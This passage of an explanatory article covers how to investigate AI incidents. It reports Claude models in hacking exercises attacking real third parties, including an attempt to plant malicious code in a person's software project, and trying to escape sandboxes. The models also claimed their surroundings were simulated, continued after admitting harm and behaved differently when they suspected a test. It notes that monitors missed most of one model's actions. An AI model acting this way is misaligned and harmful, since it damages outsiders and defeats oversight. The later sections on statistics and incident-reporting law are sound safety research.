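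Anthropic also paused the recorded runs and asked the models what they thought they were doing. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions could affect the real world. By the time it published the package, almost none did, even though the evidence that its surroundings were real had grown. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise.

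When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and claimed to be certain that nothing was real, and it stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%.

Opus 4.7's answers changed with the wording of the question. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, but when asked who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company, it answered every time that it had no permission. The second question may have prompted more careful reasoning, or it may have signalled which answer the questioner wanted.

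### Signals in the activations

Anthropic used two tools to look for beliefs that the models did not express. One measures how closely a model's activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions. The rate was 8.2% in matched sentences without that claim, so most of the signal was present even when the model was not making it.

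The other tool was a natural-language readout. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the readout described the environment as real, although the nearby text did not. Anthropic considers both results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts.

That caution seems justified. The model was handling output from real websites and databases, so its activations could easily have contained signs that they were real without those signs affecting its decisions. The assessment does not report how often the readout gives the same description in a simulated run. It also does not describe any test of whether strengthening or removing the signal changed the model's behavior.

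Some readouts described the models as building a justification for carrying on. These readouts appeared in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. As Anthropic points out, in those answers the model was arguing for continuing, so the readouts may just have summarised the text.

As a control, the investigators asked the research model whether it would go ahead if it knew that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued with the task anyway, and 10 of the 210 contained the justification signal. The investigators found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and chose to stop, but that comparison may have been very small. If it consisted of the other 15 of the 225 answers, a signal present in 5% of answers would be missing from all 15 about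 half the time.

### Searching the records

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. The AI agent that did the searching missed a group of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for an outside investigation. The transcripts contained the early Opus 4.6 incident, from January.

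Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four again is reassuring but proves little about the search's recall. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16. The investigators also knew what those four looked like, so they could more easily have missed an unfamiliar kind of incident. Recall can also differ greatly between incidents. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the old transcripts, the monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's.

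In the July figures, six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of the risk because the true exposure is limited to runs in which the connection was open and the model had run out of permitted options, and Anthropic does not say how many of those there were.

### The same model fails in a British test

Much better evidence of recurrence came from outside Anthropic. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own hacking exercise and deliberately gave the models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a real person's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment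 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

The connection was open by design, so a misconfiguration cannot explain this failure, and the exercise was not one of those involved in the four earlier incidents. The number of runs in the British test is also known, so a failure rate can be calculated. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models and found such behaviour in ten runs. If Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122, the other models misbehaved in only one of 79. However, these rates come from a single exercise and are weak evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves in others.

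Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reran the worst case for AISI. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so the model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary just before the model submitted its malicious code, adding that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every rerun. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 reruns.

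In the same situations, the researchers asked the model whether the attack was within the limits of the exercise. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it still attacked when given the task again. Anthropic found the same mismatch between a model's statements and its actions in the PyPI incident.

In Anthropic's reruns, a plain statement always stopped the original course of action, but in AISI's, a plain prohibition sometimes failed. The momentum effect may explain the difference, because AISI placed its prohibition in a long summary and Anthropic placed its statement in the latest output. The two teams worked closely together and shared their findings, so their agreement on other points is not fully independent.

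### Re-enactments and the newer models

A rerun starts from a record that already contains bad behaviour, so both organisations also built re-enactments to see how often models would begin such behaviour themselves. Anthropic used an automated auditor, a language model that creates a simulated environment and tries to draw out misconduct. In the hacking scenario, Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Another set of scenarios tested whether models would try to break out of a restricted environment (a sandbox) during ordinary programming and data work. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 hacking scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to outsiders.

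| Claude model | Anthropic: severe harm in a hacking exercise | Anthropic: attempt to leave the sandbox | AISI: attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both sets of hacking scenarios, so the PyPI upload was not a one-off. Its 59% in the sandbox tests, where the older Sonnet 4.6 did even worse at 70%, suggests the failure region extends beyond hacking exercises. The region also has limits, since none of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack in a simplified version of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

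The newer models improved on Mythos 5, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both did more severe harm in the hacking exercise than the earlier Opus 4.7. That is hard to reconcile with the hope in July that models were steadily improving. The absolute rates also depend heavily on how the testers build the scenarios and what they count. For example, Mythos 5.1's rate was about 100 times higher in Anthropic's hacking test than in AISI's.

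The results are hard to interpret because models often suspected that their situation wasn't real or that they were being tested. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's hacking scenario, the model described its situation as fake in some way. This was correct, since the scenario was a re-enactment, and some of these models might have behaved better with real targets. But a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising the test.

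The newer models' results on the original incidents were also uneven. Opus 5 held back in every rerun from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI upload, but almost never from the point where the research model had started on its target's neighbours. If Anthropic had tested Opus 5 only on the PyPI incident, the problem would have appeared to be solved. Mythos 5.1 held back in roughly 75% to 85% of reruns of each of the three incidents.

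AISI's results show how much an inherited record can affect what a model does. Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often continued the attack when the researchers gave them Mythos 5's unfinished run, even when the models said it would harm real people. In the 100 re-enactments, which started with no attack under way, they tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% and 0% of runs, respectively. How often they continued an attack is relevant to agents that take over one another's work, but it is a very misleading estimate of how often these models start one.

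### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the cause of its biased reasoning but found no definite one. Mild forms appeared in about 2–3% of training episodes, for example when the model argued that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. They did not become more common as training went on; an increase would have been a sign that training rewarded them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying its surroundings were simulated. The websites and programs in those tasks were in fact imitations. Anthropic thinks that training its models so much in simulations may have biased them towards assuming they are in one.

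One experiment came closer to a causal test. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from halfway through training and trained it further with more exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. In simulated tests, a grader scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The halfway copy averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version with the extra exercises averaged 2.8.

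Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and it now considers that a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that such training reduces the problem, but it used only 12 scenarios and does not show what caused the bias.

### How much weight each method deserves

Anthropic puts the most trust in the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about reruns and activation readouts, which depend more on technical details and leave more room for interpretation.

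This ranking is hard to reconcile with the July account, which was wrong because it took the models' written reasoning at face value. Reruns deserve more weight than Anthropic gives them in judging whether a failure will recur. The research model's transcript contained a clear and sensible explanation of why it stopped, but nothing in it could have shown that the model would continue in about 94% of reruns. Written reasoning is more useful for forming hypotheses about why a model acted. For example, it suggested that Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission, which the changed notices then confirmed.

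Language models graded most of the outputs in the assessment, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient usually distorts both results in the same direction. The fall from 69% to 23% after Opus 4.7 saw the notice is therefore more reliable than either percentage alone.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, may reach different conclusions. It is investigating the four incidents under an agreement that gives it wide access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. The initial term was eight weeks from September, with an option to extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its recent publications about Anthropic cover other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*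 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a company risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research.

METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, had already investigated the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. METR spent six days at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The inquiry covered one week of the agents' activity and a fixed list of questions, which did not include whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. The investigators had no access to the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could read what its agents had written and done but could not rerun any of its decisions to measure how often they would recur.

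## Weighing the results and deciding what to do

Most investigations end with several partial results, and someone has to decide whether to leave the system running, restrict it or repair it before better results are available. Each method tests something different and tends to mislead in a different way.

| Method | Question it answers | Expected from a one-off | Expected from a systematic defect | Main false alarm | Main miss |
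|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | How often does the failure return in the same situation? | Almost never | Repeatedly | Fixed random numbers, or a fixed image, reproduce an accident every time | The rerun lacks a condition that mattered, such as server load |
| Counterfactual replay | What does the failure depend on? | Too few failures to compare | One change alters the failure rate, and the placebo doesn't | Restarting gave the system a second chance | Either of two causes is enough, so removing one changes nothing |
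| Perturbation search | How wide is the failure region? | No more failures than around matched successes | Many failures across a plausible range | A determined search finds failures near any input | Nobody varied the factor that triggers the failure |
| Internal representations | Do the failures share a mechanism? | No signature that works on new failures | A signature that predicts new failures, which stop when it is removed | A chance pattern among thousands of features | The tool can't detect the relevant information |
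| Record search | Has it happened before? | Few or no cases for the exposure | Earlier cases with the same suspected cause | The query matches unrelated failures | Earlier cases left no trace in the logs |
| Statistical monitoring | How often does it happen in real use? | No excess over the background rate | More failures in the suspected circumstances | People report more, but the system fails no more often | Too little use, or a defect already in the background rate |

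These are typical results, and a mild defect can easily look like a one-off.

### Three recurrences in 20 reruns

Suppose an office agent has emailed a confidential file to the wrong customer. An investigator runs the task again 20 times, safely isolated from real customers, and the agent makes the same mistake three times. The likelihood ratio depends on two assumed recurrence rates, *d* for a systematic defect and *r* for a one-off:

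likelihood ratio = [*d*³ × (1 − *d*)¹⁷] / [*r*³ × (1 − *r*)¹⁷]

| Assumed rate for a one-off | Ratio if a defect would recur in 15% of reruns | Ratio if a defect would recur in 40% of reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 220,000 | 11,000 |
| 1% | 250 | 13 |
| 5% | 4 | 0.2 |

So the same three recurrences can be overwhelming evidence of a defect or mild evidence against one. An investigator who had expected a defect to recur in 80% of reruns would get a ratio below one in a million, which appears to favour a one-off. The ratio is that small because 80% fits the results even worse than a one-off rate of 1% does. The 1% rate also fits badly, since it would produce three or more recurrences in only about one in 1,000 such sets of reruns.

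The 15% column gives the highest ratio of any assumed rate because 15% is exactly the share observed. An investigator who picks the rate after seeing the results will therefore overstate the evidence for a defect. One alternative is to treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible for a defect, which gives a ratio of about 50 against a one-off rate of 1%.

The one-off rate also needs evidence. The investigator can estimate it by rerunning similar tasks that went well and counting how often the agent misdirects a file. The web agents in the SymTrace study failed about half the reruns of tasks they had originally completed, so a background rate of 1% for failures of any kind would have been far too low for them.

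The probability of a defect also depends on the prior odds. If the odds were 1 to 10 before the reruns, a ratio of 13 raises the probability to 56% and a ratio of 250 raises it to 96%. If the odds were 1 to 100, the same ratios raise it to 11% and about 71%. The prior odds should already account for the original failure, so it can't also count as a 21st run.

For many decisions, how often the failure happens matters more than whether it is called one-off or systematic. If it recurs in three of 20 reruns, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 3% to 38%. A company that won't accept a 3% chance of sending a customer's file to a stranger already knows enough to act.

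### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

Suppose the investigator also tries 200 variations of the task in the same restored environment, and the results have a likelihood ratio of 20 by themselves. Multiplying by the 13 from the reruns gives 260. This is correct only if the two sets of results are independent once we know whether there is a defect. In general, the probability of seeing both is:

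P(reruns and variations) = P(reruns) × P(variations, given the reruns)

The investigator has to work this out separately for a defect and for a one-off. A flaw in the reconstruction can make a large difference. Say there is a 5% chance that the restored environment lacks the customer address book, so that the agent has to guess addresses. Suppose also that this flaw would make both results as probable as a real defect would. The combined ratio is then:

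1 / (0.05 + 0.95/260) ≈ 19

Further tests in that environment can't raise the ratio above 20 (1/0.05), so an hour checking the address book would be more useful than running another thousand variations.

A search of the company's real email logs doesn't depend on the restored environment. Suppose that, in the 10,000 relevant emails still in the logs, a defect would have misdirected two files on average, while one-off errors would have misdirected only 0.05. The chance of finding at least one earlier case is 86% with a defect and 4.9% without, so finding one gives a ratio of about 18. Multiplying that by the earlier ratio of 19 gives roughly 330. A sceptical engineer who started from odds of 1 to 100 should then put the probability of a defect at about 77%. Multiplying all three original ratios would have given 98%.

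A shared grader causes similar trouble. Suppose a language model decides whether each email went to the wrong person, and it wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. A one-off failure will then produce two flagged reruns in 20 on average, and three flagged reruns are slightly more probable from a one-off than from a defect with a true rate of 15%. Using the same grader on the 200 variations would repeat the error. In this case the problem is easy to fix, because somebody can read the three emails.

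An investigator can more easily miss the main cause of a failure when several tests share one hypothesis. Someone who thinks the agent confuses customers with similar names may search the logs for similar names, vary the names in the task and train a probe to detect name confusion. All three tests could support this explanation even if an outdated address book causes most of the real failures. A colleague who doubts the explanation should propose a test that would give different results depending on the cause, such as giving the agent an outdated address for a customer with an unusual name.

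### Which test to run next

A sensible order starts with whatever is cheap, harmless or impossible to do later:

1. Save the logs, the state and a copy of the exact version that failed.
2. Decide whether to restrict the system during the investigation.
3. Read the incident's log and the system's design for a rule that would apply elsewhere, and search existing records for earlier cases.
4. Rerun the incident unchanged, unless the system is a fixed image model that will just repeat its answer.
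5. If the failure recurs often enough to compare rates, change the suspected cause and run placebos alongside.
6. Test variations of the incident and of matched successes.
7. Examine the model's activations if the weights are available and competing explanations remain.

Monitoring should run throughout, but a hospital that can test its model on stored scans shouldn't rely on waiting for more missed cancers.

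The investigator should choose a stopping rule before the first rerun, because someone who continues until the result looks convincing may just be stopping at a lucky streak. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule that allows a decision after every trial. Using such a rule, the investigator might stop when the likelihood ratio of a defect to a one-off reaches 20 or falls to 1/20. If we assume that a defect recurs in 15% of reruns and a one-off in 1%, each recurrence multiplies the ratio by 15 and each clean rerun multiplies it by about 0.86. The test then favours a one-off after 20 clean reruns in a row. It favours a defect after two recurrences, provided there have been at most 15 clean reruns.

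If the assumed rates are right, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most 5% in either direction. But if the defect recurs in only 5% of reruns, the first 20 will all be clean 36% of the time.

The investigation can stop when no plausible result of the next test would change the decision. If the company will take away the agent's permission to send files regardless of the result, it doesn't need a test to justify that, though it may still need one to design the repair.

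### Restricting the system before the cause is known

A company doesn't need to think a defect more likely than not before it acts. A rough rule is to restrict the system if:

(probability of a defect) × (failures expected during the investigation if there is one) × (harm per failure) > (cost of the restriction)

Suppose a hospital estimates a 20% chance that its tumour detector has a defect that would make it miss two cancers during a month-long investigation. The expected harm is 0.4 missed cancers, and most hospitals would probably pay a second radiologist to read the scans for that month to avoid it, even though the detector is probably fine.

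A narrow restriction depends on a guess about the cause. Blocking the office agent only for customers with similar names would not help if the cause was an outdated address book. Requiring a person to approve every outgoing file would work in either case. A clean record under such a restriction is not evidence that the agent has improved, so the company should keep recording which address the agent would have chosen.

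US regulators took a partial step of this kind in 1969, when wheels on some General Motors pickup trucks were breaking. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975) says officials believed the wheels were defective, while GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks. With the summer camping season approaching, the officials accepted a letter that only warned owners about loads and tire pressure, and GM began sending it to 280,000 of them. The two sides were still arguing in court about the cause six years later.

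### What the law presumes about recurrence

The investigation of the wheels began with one accident, reported in a letter from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. GM then found 53 failures in its records. By the time of the lawsuit, the government had statements from 160 owners about 436 failures, and a statistician projected that the total would have been 1,503 if the government had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure. GM had fitted about 810,000 of the wheels, so even the projected failures amounted to only 0.2% of them.

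The 1966 vehicle-safety law was little help in deciding whether failures amounted to a defect, because it circularly defined a defect as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a vehicle or part is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes foreseeable misuse, such as moderate overloading, but failures from ordinary ageing and wear don't count. A "significant" number is more than a trivial one, and whether a number is significant depends on the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance for safety.

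The government can prove that a part meant to last as long as the vehicle is defective by showing a significant number of failures, without proving their cause. The manufacturer can rebut this by proving that the failures came from abuse or neglect it could not have foreseen. The court rejected both GM's view that only failures within the specified load limits counted and the trial court's view that the cause was irrelevant. It sent the case back because some trucks had carried very heavy loads, without deciding whether the wheels were defective. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the federal trial court in Washington described the effect of showing a significant number of failures as a rebuttable presumption of a defect in the whole class of vehicles.

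This approach infers future failures from past ones without requiring anyone to identify the mechanism. It also allows for defects that appear only under some conditions. In the 1975 ruling's example, a part that fails in police cars but not in family cars might not require a warning to all owners. The test is less useful after a single crash of a driverless car, when there is no significant number of failures. But a manufacturer can still conclude from engineering evidence that a defect exists, as Cruise did after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

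The rules for medical devices are written on the assumption that a malfunction will recur. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives a company 30 calendar days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. The company must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat, in the same device or a similar one, would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm. Most of the device reports the FDA receives each year concern malfunctions like these.

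A manufacturer must therefore assume that a malfunction will happen again and judge how dangerous that would be, so it can't avoid reporting by arguing that the malfunction was a freak event. The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* sets a low bar, treating a malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence "is not remote". Under a separate rule in the eCFR, the deadline drops to five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

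This scheme is hard to apply to diagnostic AI. UTMB defines a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If a company advertises that its detector finds 90% of tumours, one missed tumour is arguably within the specification. It may take several misses to show that the device has malfunctioned.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the duty to report depends on harm that has already happened. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider usually has up to 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for disruption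 of critical infrastructure or certain infringements that affect several countries.

A provider must report such an incident even if it will never happen again, but need not report a near miss that will probably recur. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early-warning system for "potentially harmful patterns", so the authorities have to find patterns across reports, and they will have fewer cases to compare if near misses are left out. California's SB 53 goes slightly further. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers cases where a frontier model, outside a test, deceives its developer to evade monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows.

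The EU rule also protects evidence. A provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission lists software updates, configuration changes and modified logs as possible alterations. A company that wants to install a fix quickly should therefore preserve the old version.

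Most of this has little practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, left Article 73 unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Some providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model will report to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights.

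### Checking a fix

Engineers should put the old and new versions through the same reruns. If they rerun only the new version and it doesn't fail, the replay software might be the reason, rather than the fix. Suppose the old version of the office agent misdirects the file in three of 20 reruns and the new version in none. If the fix did nothing, there would still be a 12% chance that all three failures came from the old version. With 60 reruns each, and nine failures against none, that chance drops to about one in 700.

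Nearby cases matter more than the incident itself for testing a repair, because the engineers have probably studied the incident for weeks. Before the repair begins, the investigator should withhold some of the failing variations from the engineers, who might otherwise fix only the cases they can see. Some runs should also start from the beginning of the task, because a new model that continues from the old one's half-finished mistake may behave worse than it would by itself, as Mythos 5.1 did in the British reruns.

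A fix can cause more failures than it prevents. Suppose the old agent failed once in 10,000 tasks, and the fix ends those failures but breaks one ordinary task in 1,000. The new agent fails ten times as often, yet it has a 61% chance of passing a test of 500 ordinary tasks without a failure. By the rule of three, it would have to complete about 3,000 ordinary tasks without a failure to rule out a new failure rate of one in 1,000 or higher with 95% confidence.

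After release, the same arithmetic gives the amount of real use needed to show that the fix works. Suppose the old agent misdirected one confidential file in 5,000.

| Misdirected files since the fix | Files needed to show a rate below 1 in 5,000 | Files needed to show a rate below 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 23,700 | 237,000 |
| 2 | 31,500 | 315,000 |

The table uses 95% confidence and treats the old rate as known. If the old rate came from ten failures in 50,000 files, showing an improvement would take about 17,500 files without a failure instead of 15,000. The count includes only files that the new version sent in the circumstances where the old one failed. If 1% of emails carry a confidential file, it takes 1.5 million emails to reach 15,000 files.

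The company should also sort any later failures by cause, since a repair can remove one cause and leave another, as Waymo's school-bus violations after its update suggest. Sometimes collecting enough cases to confirm a repair takes too long. A hospital that needs months of scans read without error to confirm one has good reason to keep the second radiologist until then.
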